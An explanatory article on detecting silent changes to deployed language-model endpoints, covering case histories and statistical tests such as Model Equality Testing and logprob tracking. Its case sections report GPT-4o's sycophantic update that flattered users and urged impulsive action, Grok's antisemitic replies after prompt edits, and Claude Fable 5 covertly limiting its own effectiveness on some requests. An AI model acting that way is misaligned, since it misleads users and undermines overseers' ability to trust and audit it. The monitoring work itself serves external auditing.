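# Monitoring deployed AI systems from outside: detecting silent model changes and outdated assessments

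## How deployed AI systems change without notice

A deployed AI system is a trained model together with the software and machines a company uses to offer it to users. Large language models, which produce text and underlie most chatbots and coding tools, usually reach paying users through an endpoint, an address at which one company serves one named model. That company is the provider, whether it developed the model or hosts somebody else's. Developers, outside researchers and government institutes test these systems for safety and fairness and publish findings that describe each system as it was when tested. Providers keep changing their systems afterwards, sometimes within weeks, and do not always announce the changes.

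Outside monitors try to detect such changes without the provider's help. They repeatedly send the same queries to an endpoint, save the answers, and test whether new answers still resemble the old ones. The changes such a test could detect depend on which parts of the system can change, and a single answer passes through more layers than most users suppose.

### One request, from name to answer

Suppose a recruitment firm's software asks a language model to summarize a job application. The request includes a model identifier, the name by which the customer asks for a particular model. Some identifiers are dated snapshots, which the provider intends to keep tied to one fixed version. Others are aliases, which the provider may point at a newer version, so the firm can end up using a different model without changing its software. A model in a consumer product can also change while its name stays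 the same. OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that it was updating that model to be more reliable with facts. It kept the name, so users who missed the announcement could not have learned of the update from the label.

The request next reaches a router, software that picks the machines to answer it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how the company serves its Claude models on three families of chips, through its own API (application programming interface, the channel through which programs send requests) and through the cloud services of Amazon and Google. The same identifier can therefore lead to different kinds of machines, and a new routing rule changes which customers get which kind.

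The provider or an app developer may put a system prompt before the job application that the model reads. This prompt contains standing instructions on tone, length or forbidden subjects, and the user normally does not see it. Changing the instructions requires only a text edit, with no training.

A provider can also change the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. It can swap them for another model's weights or alter them by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

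The weights do their work one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step they turn the text so far into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that customers can often choose. Take three candidate tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At *T* = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At *T* = 0.5 the favourite rises to 0.87, and at *T* = 2 it drops to 0.51. As *T* approaches zero the favourite takes everything, so at temperature zero the software simply picks the most probable token. At higher settings it draws at random according to the probabilities, which is why the same question can get two different answers from a system that nobody has changed.

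A logprob is the logarithm of one of these probabilities. At *T* = 1, it is about −0.41 for the most likely token and −2.41 for the least likely. Some providers return logprobs along with the text. Logprobs reveal much more than the text does, because the most likely token's probability can fall from 0.67 to 0.60 without changing which token is chosen at temperature zero.

Quantization reduces a model's numerical precision by storing its weights in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the quantized version fits on fewer chips and costs less to run. Quantization also changes the weights slightly, which slightly changes the model's output probabilities.

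The inference software, which runs the model, groups requests from many customers, stores intermediate results for reuse and draws the tokens. It runs on chips that differ in the order in which they add long columns of numbers and in where they round, which changes the last digits of the result. This usually doesn't affect the output. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, the last digits determine which one is chosen, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on that choice. Providers have good commercial reasons to keep adjusting these layers. In *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), OpenAI credited the low prices of a new model family to optimizations at every major layer of its stack.

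Last, other programs may inspect the request or the finished summary. These filters can block an answer or send the request to a different model.

Engineers usually judge a service by figures such as uptime and speed, which do not measure how the model behaves. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that an endpoint can therefore look healthy while updates to its weights, routing, caching or hardware change what is effectively being served. The paper also reports large differences in stability between providers serving the same nominal model, and within single providers.

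How much of this an outsider can see depends on their access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies, distinguishes three levels of access, each including the one before. Black-box access lets someone send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as token probabilities or the reasoning it writes out before answering. White-box access adds the weights, the architecture and all the intermediate values the model computes. An ordinary paying customer has black-box access, plus limited grey-box access if the provider returns token probabilities. Outside evaluators often have no more than that, and the developer decides whether they get it.

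### Three cases from 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, including one that began when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics. In a statement that 404 Media added to *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorized change made to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments* (Kachwala, 2025) reported that the change had bypassed the company's normal review. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could follow every edit, and to staff a monitoring team around the clock.

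Users had already caught one change because they could read the prompt. In February, they spotted an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) quoted Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, as saying that the company reverted it as soon as people pointed it out.

Grok's prompts failed again late on 7 July, when an update to code upstream of the bot restored a set of discarded instructions. These included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend the politically correct and a direction to reply to a post just as a human would. Grok produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the company's explanation, which Engadget reprinted in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In a passage quoted by NDTV, xAI added that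 the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Safety tests of the model alone could therefore have given the same results that week as before. The published prompts were not much help either. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, wrote at the time that the line about political correctness was missing from the prompt history xAI had released, and he attributed this to xAI updating the published prompts by hand.

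Claude's problems in August and September 2025 were unintended and arose lower in the stack. On 5 August, Anthropic's router began sending about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could accept much longer texts. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The share never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

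The misrouting affected users unevenly because the routing was "sticky", meaning that a user who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. An outsider could easily have missed the fault. Ten independent queries in the worst hour would all have reached the right servers about 17% of the time, and at the original misrouting rate of 0.8%, they would have done so 92% of the time.

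Two more faults arrived in the last week of August. A misconfiguration on servers with Google's chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear, so a question in English might get an answer containing Thai characters. The second fault involved numerical precision. Claude's probabilities were in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, had converted some of the operations to 32 bits. Parts of the system then ranked different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped altogether. Anthropic had worked around the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause, but this exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the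 next, depending on what other operations had run before it.

By Anthropic's account, users began complaining in early August, and the company opened its investigation late that month. Its evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. On 9 September, *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quoted a company notice that "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests had been degraded since 5 August. The postmortem, which Anthropic announced on 17 September on its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that 16% of requests were affected during one hour on 31 August. The notice and the figure are compatible, since the 16% covers only that hour, but a customer who had relied on Claude that day would have wanted the larger number.

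In April 2025, OpenAI deliberately changed the weights of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI edited the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

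The company's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how such an update is made. OpenAI trains the model on ideal responses, then has it write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users produced good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but no test before release measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. It did not proactively announce the change because it expected the effect to be subtle. It had made five major updates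 to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year.

### Cases from 2026

Claude Code got worse again in the spring of 2026, for reasons unrelated to the model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product. On 4 March the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how long the model thinks before it answers, and told users so in a dialog. On 26 March it shipped an efficiency measure meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions left idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn, so Claude continued working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies, after weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. A broader set of evaluations later found a 3% drop on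 one test, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The API was unaffected, so someone monitoring only the API would not have detected the problems that users of the product were reporting.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard against requests for help with building frontier AI models. The model would still answer these requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that the user could not see. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed this in one paragraph of the 319-page system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests, and estimated that it affected roughly 0.03% of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, and Anthropic agreed to send flagged requests visibly to an older model instead. The company said it had hidden the safeguard because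 people can probe one they can see, so a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and ship sooner (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). The safeguard came with the release, so the model had not changed over time, but it behaved differently on this subject, and a customer could not have told from the replies alone.

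Providers often give less explanation than this. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which covered three components of its API. In the opening notice, OpenAI promised an update but did not name a cause.

These cases are a skewed sample, because they came to light only when the effects were obvious enough for users to complain or when somebody read a very long document to the end. They don't show how many less obvious changes went unnoticed. Nearly everything outsiders know about the causes also came from the companies themselves. For example, users could see that Claude had got worse, but they could not have found the compiler bug.

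### The proposal to measure changes from outside

Evaluators run into the same problem. Brundage and colleagues list among their practical obstacles model updates that arrive mid-evaluation and invalidate the results, and providers that swap in quantized or weaker models without notice when demand is high. They name no provider and cite no source for the swaps, and they say this part of their survey draws on direct experience where published evidence is lacking. Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. An evaluator with black-box access has limited means of checking either statement.

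In an appendix on continuous monitoring, Brundage and colleagues propose a partial remedy. They accept that third parties cannot review every adjustment a developer makes, and that trying to would be excessive. "At minimum", they want third parties to automate more of the measurement of system changes, at least where this takes relatively few resources, so that auditors depend less on companies' own reports. Seeing some of the significant changes as they happened would help the public and auditors tell whether an earlier assessment had outlived its "shelf life". Elsewhere, they want audit findings to carry explicit conditions and to lapse when those conditions are no longer met.

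Brundage and colleagues name stampr-AI as an early effort in this direction. It checks APIs for changes in "model fingerprints". A fingerprint is a compact record of how an endpoint answers a fixed set of queries, kept for later comparison. They give the project a single sentence and do not explain how it takes its fingerprints, which endpoints it covers or how often it raises a false alarm.

The appendix makes its case in two paragraphs. Spelled out in steps, the argument runs:

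1. An assessment describes only the system that the assessors tested.
2. Deployed systems change often, and often without notice.
3. Companies' own reports are not enough to keep outsiders informed of these changes.
4. Cheap tests from outside catch many of the changes that matter.
5. Therefore outside monitoring would show when an assessment has gone stale, meaning that it no longer describes the system in use.

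The cases above bear mainly on premises 2 and 3. Premise 4 needs different evidence because it concerns both detection and relevance. Outsiders must be able to afford a test that detects changes, and the detected changes must include the ones that affect what the assessors measured. Suppose the recruitment firm has a fairness assessment of its summaries. A switch to a different chip might set off an alarm even though the assessment is still valid. One new sentence in the firm's own system prompt could invalidate the assessment without changing anything at the endpoint.

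## What it means for a model to be the same

An alarm does not always show whether an assessment still holds, because "the same model" has several meanings and a test from outside measures only one of them. Two endpoints, or one endpoint on two dates, can share a model identifier, weights, or an output distribution, which means they give the same answers with the same probabilities. They can also get the same result on the assessed property, such as how fairly the recruitment firm's summaries treat men and women.

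### How the four senses come apart

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 changed the model's weights but kept its name. At the hosting company Parasail, a model's outputs seem to have changed even though its weights did not. In December 2025, Stability Monitor, a tool that *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* introduced, reported a change at one of Parasail's endpoints. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that it had switched to another hardware provider.

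Even "the same outputs" is ambiguous. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recorded the token probabilities of 189 endpoints every hour. At one endpoint, run by the provider Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. The paper attributes this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens and turns the model's chosen tokens back into text. Comparing only the probabilities would therefore have missed a change that was visible in the text.

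Weights can also differ when the outputs are identical. If a provider edited the model's last layer to raise every token's score by 5, each term in the probability formula would be multiplied by exp(5/*T*). These factors would cancel, leaving the probabilities unchanged. The edit has no practical purpose, but it shows that one can never fully determine a model's weights from its outputs.

A model's outputs can change without changing the property that was assessed. For example, a new model might reword every job summary but treat applicants exactly as fairly as before. The property can also change while most outputs stay the same. A hidden safeguard like the one in Claude Fable 5 would alter the answers on one subject but not the answers to ordinary prompts. Two systems therefore have the same output distribution only for a particular set of prompts, and a monitor tests only the prompts it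 sends.

A provider and an outside monitor can disagree about whether a model has changed without either being wrong. The provider can truthfully say that it has not changed the model, meaning the weights, while its customers receive different answers.

### Why identical requests get different answers

The simplest monitor would constantly raise false alarms if it saved one answer, asked the same question later at temperature zero, and flagged any difference. For Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed.

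The cause is rounding, which makes the result of an addition depend on its order. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order depends on the type of chip and on the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on it. In many kernels, the order depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server is processing together. With a large batch, each of the chip's cores can handle a whole sum. With a small batch, the kernel may split one sum among several cores to keep them in use, then combine the parts.

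He points out that the same multiplication on the same chip gives identical bits every time, although engineers often blame variation in a model's answers on parallel cores finishing in an unpredictable order. He adds that a server would repeat its answers exactly if it received the same set of requests. But customers can't control who else is using the server, so the variation looks random to them.

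Different hardware has a similar effect. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, combining two types of chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes. In one pair of runs, the model chose "know" over "have" as its next word in the first, with probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91%, and "have" over "know" in the second, with 46.65% and 46.64%. Although its weights were unchanged, one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three of them. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. The variation nearly vanished with 32-bit arithmetic.

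Providers could remove much of this randomness. With kernels that add in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 of He's answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with a first version of those kernels and 42 with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output could force a whole batch through the slower kernels and cut the server's throughput by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why deterministic serving is still used mainly for debugging and verification. The slowdown is shrinking, and *CoRun* (2026) describes a method with 15% to 324% more throughput than kernels like He's.

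Even determinism would not make the simple monitor reliable. *Vosti* (2026) found mismatched scores in the deterministic modes of two widely used inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, after varying conditions such as the batch size and the reuse of stored results. The paper also defines determinism only for a fixed deployment configuration, so a provider could meet that definition and still give different answers after moving to new chips.

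### Testing two sets of answers

A monitor has to compare sets of answers. Let *P* be the distribution that produced the answers collected at the start (the reference sample), and let *Q* be the distribution that produces the answers today. The monitor tests the null hypothesis that *P* = *Q* for the prompts in use. The test can report a change that did not happen, which is a false alarm, or miss one that did. Its power against a particular change is the probability that it detects that change.

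A permutation test works as follows. Suppose a monitor asks an endpoint the same yes-or-no question ten times in March and gets nine yeses, then asks ten more times in June and gets three. The difference is six. If nothing has changed, "March" and "June" are arbitrary labels, and any other way of dealing the 20 answers into two groups of ten was equally likely. There are 184,756 ways to deal them. The pile holds 12 yeses and 8 noes, and these deals give a difference of six or more:

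| Yeses labelled March | Yeses labelled June | Number of deals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 66 × 1 = 66 |
| 9 | 3 | 220 × 8 = 1,760 |
| 3 | 9 | 220 × 8 = 1,760 |
| 2 | 10 | 66 × 1 = 66 |

In the second row, for example, there are 220 ways to choose nine of the 12 yeses and 8 ways to choose one of the 8 noes. The total is 3,652 deals, or 2.0% of all deals. This percentage is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true. A monitor set beforehand to raise an alarm below 5% would raise one. With four yeses in June instead of three, the p-value would be 5.7% and it would not.

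With only ten answers, this test would detect a fall in the endpoint's true rate of yeses from 90% to 60% only about 15% of the time, so failing to detect a change is weak evidence that there was none. The p-value is also not the probability that the model is unchanged, because that probability also depends on how often such endpoints change. The shuffling is valid only if the answers are independent. Anthropic's sticky routing in August 2025 would have broken that condition, since ten queries from one user could all have gone to the same misconfigured server.

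Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed changes, so detectors that use different thresholds are hard to compare. Researchers often compare them by ROC AUC instead. They use each detector to score many pairs of samples from unchanged models and many from changed ones. The ROC AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen changed pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one. If three unchanged pairs score 1, 2 and 3 and three changed pairs score 2.5, 4 and 5, the changed pair scores higher in eight of the nine possible comparisons, for a ROC AUC of 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The name comes from an equivalent definition, the area under a curve that plots detections against false alarms at every threshold. Because this includes thresholds with far more false alarms than any monitor would tolerate, a good ROC AUC doesn't guarantee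 good performance at the threshold in use.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used the two-sample test to audit commercial endpoints. An auditor collects completions, the texts a model writes in reply, from a reference and from the endpoint, using the same prompts and settings for both. The reference can be a copy of the model that the auditor runs from published weights, to check whether the provider serves what it advertises, or the endpoint's own earlier completions, to check for change over time.

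Yes-or-no answers are easy to count. Completions of 50 tokens, from a vocabulary of 128,256, have more than 10²⁵⁵ possible forms, and a sample of a few hundred may not contain the same one twice. The auditor needs a measure of how alike two different completions are, which statisticians call a kernel (no relation to the programs on the chip). Gao and colleagues mainly use a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions where two completions have the same token. From this they calculate the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

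MMD = (average similarity within *P*) + (average similarity within *Q*) − 2 × (average similarity between *P* and *Q*)

Suppose the reference produced "the old house" and "the old barn", and the endpoint produced "an old house" and "an old barn". If each word is a token, the two reference completions match in two positions, as do the two endpoint completions. The four pairs of one reference completion and one endpoint completion match in 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, for an average of 1.5. The MMD is 2 + 2 − (2 × 1.5) = 1, or about 0.33 after dividing by the length so that a completion's similarity to itself is 1. A permutation test, or repeated sampling from the reference, shows whether a value that large could easily arise by chance.

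The Hamming kernel ignores how words combine. An endpoint that writes "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half has an MMD of zero from one that writes "red bus" and "blue car" equally often, because both endpoints use each word equally often in each position. Gao and colleagues accept this limitation. Kernels without this limitation can eventually detect any difference, but they need many more samples.

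The simulations used sets of 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages, with about ten completions per prompt from each version being compared. They compared five full-precision models with quantized versions and with watermarked ones, whose text carries a hidden statistical pattern that identifies its source. The test's median power was 77.4% at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, but power varied widely. The test always detected the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, but detected the 8-bit version only 8% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate. For the older Llama-3 8B, it detected the 8-bit version 79% of the time.

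The test also detected light fine-tuning. After Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 code samples for one pass, the test used Wikipedia prompts to distinguish it from the original model more than half the time. This suggests that monitors don't need to guess which subject a provider has been training on.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, serving four Llama models. They used the Wikipedia prompts throughout and, for the two smaller models, added coding problems and general instructions. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints failed the test: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate.

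What does a failure mean? The test cannot identify the cause. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which looks like a different model. But its completions were also unusually alike, and the same weights at a lower temperature could produce that too. A pass is no proof of full precision either. Together AI disclosed at the time that it used quantization, and its endpoints passed every test. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The paper declares this and says that the company did not see the work before publication.)

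The distance was also a rough guide to performance. On the coding problems, the MMD between pairs of endpoints or model versions accounted for about 39% of the variation in their differences in accuracy. Some pairs were far apart but scored almost equally badly. In one, Perplexity's endpoint wrote incorrect code and a 4-bit version of the same model wrote nonsense.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, retested the method and found it even weaker on smaller models, where its power to detect 8-bit quantization stayed below 20%. On larger models, its power fell when they mixed the substitute's answers with genuine ones, as a provider might do by sending only some requests to a cheaper model.

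Later researchers have mostly kept Gao and colleagues' formulation and looked for cheaper evidence. Zhu and colleagues' test, as described in *DiFR* (2025), takes one completion per prompt from the endpoint and about 100 from a local copy of the model. This saves on paid queries but requires the weights. Chauvin and colleagues compare token probabilities instead of text, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses single output tokens. These last two methods beat Model Equality Testing on a benchmark of small changes.

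### Comparing features of the text

An auditor can also reduce each text to a few measurements and compare those. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) asked five older OpenAI models for fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as word count, vocabulary and emotional tone. They compared each feature using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which calculates the share of texts at or below each possible value in two samples and takes the largest gap between the shares. If 70% of the March reviews have at most 100 words and only 40% of the June reviews do, the gap at 100 words is 0.30. The test converts the largest gap into a p-value. Dima and colleagues describe this as the probability that the two samples came from the same model, which is the same misreading discussed in the yes-or-no example.

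Testing more features makes false alarms more likely. With ten independent features, each tested at a 5% significance threshold, an unchanged model would set off at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so the threshold for each feature would be 0.5%.

Word count was the simplest feature and one of the best. The researchers also mixed the outputs of two models in different proportions to simulate a model change that happens while a monitor is still collecting text. With 11,000 texts in each sample, word count distinguished 97% of the pairs of samples whose proportions differed by 3 percentage points and none of those that differed by 2. The best individual features could therefore detect a partial rollout, but this test used far more text than Model Equality Testing, which used about 250 short completions per side.

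Another experiment added a line to the system prompt of Llama 3 70B telling it to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever". Its book reviews read much as before, but the average sentiment score across 3,000 reviews fell from 0.58 to 0.42, and the test easily detected the difference. A line about being the brightest and happiest model also lowered the score, to 0.48. The test was right that something had changed, but the direction of the shift would have been a poor clue to what the change was.

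Feature tests raise alarms that a person can understand, such as that the reviews got longer or more negative. They miss any change that doesn't affect the chosen features. The main comparisons were also between quite different models, so the results provide little evidence about whether the tests detect quantization or light fine-tuning.

### Does a server upgrade make a new model?

In their work on token probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues count any systematic difference in outputs as a change, including differences caused by new chips or new inference software. Their reason is that any such difference could affect research or software that depends on the endpoint. By this standard, Parasail gave its customers a new model when it replaced its hardware, though anyone who defines a model by its weights would disagree.

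The 2026 paper on single tokens formally defines an unchanged model as one with the same weights. By that definition the alarm at Parasail was presumably false, but under *P* = *Q* it was correct. Yet the paper also lists the choice of chip among the changes that affect outputs, and its method is meant to detect changes of any origin. Comparing published false-alarm rates therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

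Unchanged weights are a poor standard for deciding whether a deployed model is still the same. In August 2025, a compiler bug at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers without changing its weights. If a model counts as changed only when its weights change, a monitor that caught this bug would have raised a false alarm. Anyone who assesses a model through an endpoint is testing the weights together with the hardware and software that run them, so a server upgrade also changes what is being tested, if only slightly.

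But strict equality of outputs is too demanding. Suppose a provider runs several types of machine and sends a share *w*ₕ of requests to type *h*, which produces answers with distribution *P*ₕ. A customer who can't tell the machines apart then sees the mixture

*P* = Σₕ *w*ₕ*P*ₕ

and *P* shifts whenever the provider rebalances its traffic, even if every machine and every weight stays the same. A test with enough queries would detect the shift. In November 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change at almost every check of one provider, DeepInfra, which was serving the open-weight model Kimi K2. The endpoint run by the model's own developer, Moonshot, showed none. If every systematic difference made a new model, DeepInfra would have been serving a new one every few hours.

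Gao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by deciding in advance which differences to accept. They counted both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights as the genuine model, and failed an endpoint only if its answers differed from both. A monitor without access to the weights can instead set a tolerance, and raise an alarm only when the distance between *P* and *Q* exceeds the endpoint's usual variation. To measure that variation, it has to collect its reference sample at different hours and on different days, because a sample from one quiet afternoon could make the next morning's traffic look like a new model. A shift that exceeds the tolerance is unusual, but it may not affect anything that an assessor measured.

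## Detecting changes from token probabilities

Auditing an endpoint with Model Equality Testing cost less than a dollar in 2024, which is cheap for a single check but expensive for hourly checks on hundreds of endpoints. Most of the money pays for generated text, which is an inefficient way to estimate the probabilities behind it. For example, an update might lower the probability of an endpoint's most likely token from 0.67 to 0.60. A monitor that counted how often the token appeared would need roughly 740 answers from before the update and 740 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the provider returns logprobs, one reply from before the update and one from after it show the token's logprob falling from −0.40 to −0.51.

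Logprobs also vary between identical requests. When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025, each token's logprob fluctuated around a steady average. Their method, logprob tracking, therefore compares averages instead of single replies. Temperature doesn't affect it, because the monitor uses the probabilities themselves (at *T* = 1) and ignores which token the endpoint sampled.

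### The test step by step

1. The monitor sends the prompt "x" and requests one token of output, together with the logprobs of the most probable candidates. Providers that offer this return between 5 and 20 of them.
2. It repeats the request *N* times on each of the two dates. In the main experiments, *N* was 10.
3. It lists every token that appeared in any reply. Where a reply lacks one of these tokens, the monitor fills in the lowest logprob in that reply. The true value can't be higher than this, but it may be much lower.
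4. It averages each token's logprob on each date, and then averages the absolute differences over all *n* tokens:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*ā*ᵢ − *b̄*ᵢ|

where *ā*ᵢ is the average logprob of token *i* on the first date and *b̄*ᵢ its average on the second.

5. A permutation test on the pooled replies turns *S* into a p-value.

Take an endpoint that returns its top three tokens, and a monitor that sends two requests in March and two in June. Brackets mark the filled-in values:

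| Token | March, first | March, second | March average | June, first | June, second | June average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | −0.50 | −0.54 | −0.52 | −0.80 | −0.84 | −0.82 | 0.30 |
| "It" | −1.50 | −1.46 | −1.48 | −1.10 | −1.06 | −1.08 | 0.40 |
| "The" | −2.50 | (−2.54) | −2.52 | −2.60 | −2.64 | −2.62 | 0.10 |
| "X" | (−2.50) | −2.54 | −2.52 | (−2.60) | (−2.64) | −2.62 | 0.10 |

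The differences add up to 0.90, so *S* = 0.90/4 = 0.225. There are six ways to deal the four replies into a "March" pair and a "June" pair. Two of them give 0.225, two give 0.04 and two give 0, so the p-value is 2/6, or 33%. Four replies are too few for any difference to look convincing, however large it is. With ten replies on each date, the p-value can fall to about 0.001%. (In practice the software tries a random selection of the deals.)

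The filled-in values are only rough. The true logprob of "X" in June might have been −9, and the table would still show −2.62. The filled-in values also probably explain how the test caught the change at Chutes that altered the tokens' text but not their probabilities. The old tokens were missing from the new replies and the new tokens from the old replies, so the software would have filled in low values for all of them, and *S* would have risen sharply.

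Chauvin and colleagues test models with a one-letter prompt, "x". They reason that fine-tuning and quantization typically alter all of a model's weights, so the effects should reach even a meaningless prompt. They tried 16 prompts, from one or two tokens up to 33, and kept "x" because the longest had a ROC AUC only about one percentage point better than the shortest. Their reasoning doesn't cover changes that don't affect the first output token. For example, a provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. They think such changes are rare.

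### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure how small a change the test can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It takes a model and produces 58 altered versions of it, with each type of change growing in powers of two:

| Change | Smallest | Largest | Versions per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 step | 512 steps | 10 |
| LoRA fine-tuning, a cheaper kind | 1 step | 512 steps | 10 |
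| Pruning (removing) the smallest weights | 1 in 1,024 | all | 11 |
| Pruning random weights | 1 in 1,024 | all | 11 |
| Adding random noise to every weight | standard deviation of 1/32,768 | standard deviation of 1 | 16 |

Each fine-tuning step used one conversation from a public collection of real chats with GPT-4. Chauvin and colleagues chose these chats because they resemble what such models already write, which makes the training hard to detect. They also expected most real updates to be subtle.

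They applied the benchmark to five open-weight models, which produced 290 altered versions, and ran everything on their own machines. To imitate other customers' traffic, they mixed unrelated prompts with their test prompts in every batch. They compared each original with itself 1,000 times and with each of its altered versions 1,000 times, using ten replies per prompt on each side.

The researchers tested logprob tracking against Model Equality Testing and against an exam. For the exam, they compared the models' accuracy on each of the 100 abstract algebra questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of language models' knowledge.

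| Method | ROC AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost of a year's hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 | $0.14 |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 | $146 |

The cost estimates assume that GPT-4.1 charges $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. They cover one answer an hour to each of a method's prompts, although a full test needs ten answers on each side. A monitor can collect the ten over ten hours and reuse them in later tests. Buying ten new answers every hour would raise the cost of logprob tracking from 14 cents to about $1.42 a year. The assumed prices are also a little high. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-4.1* gives launch prices of $2 and $8, which would lower the 14 cents to about 9. With either adjustment, logprob tracking remains about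 1,000 times cheaper than Model Equality Testing.

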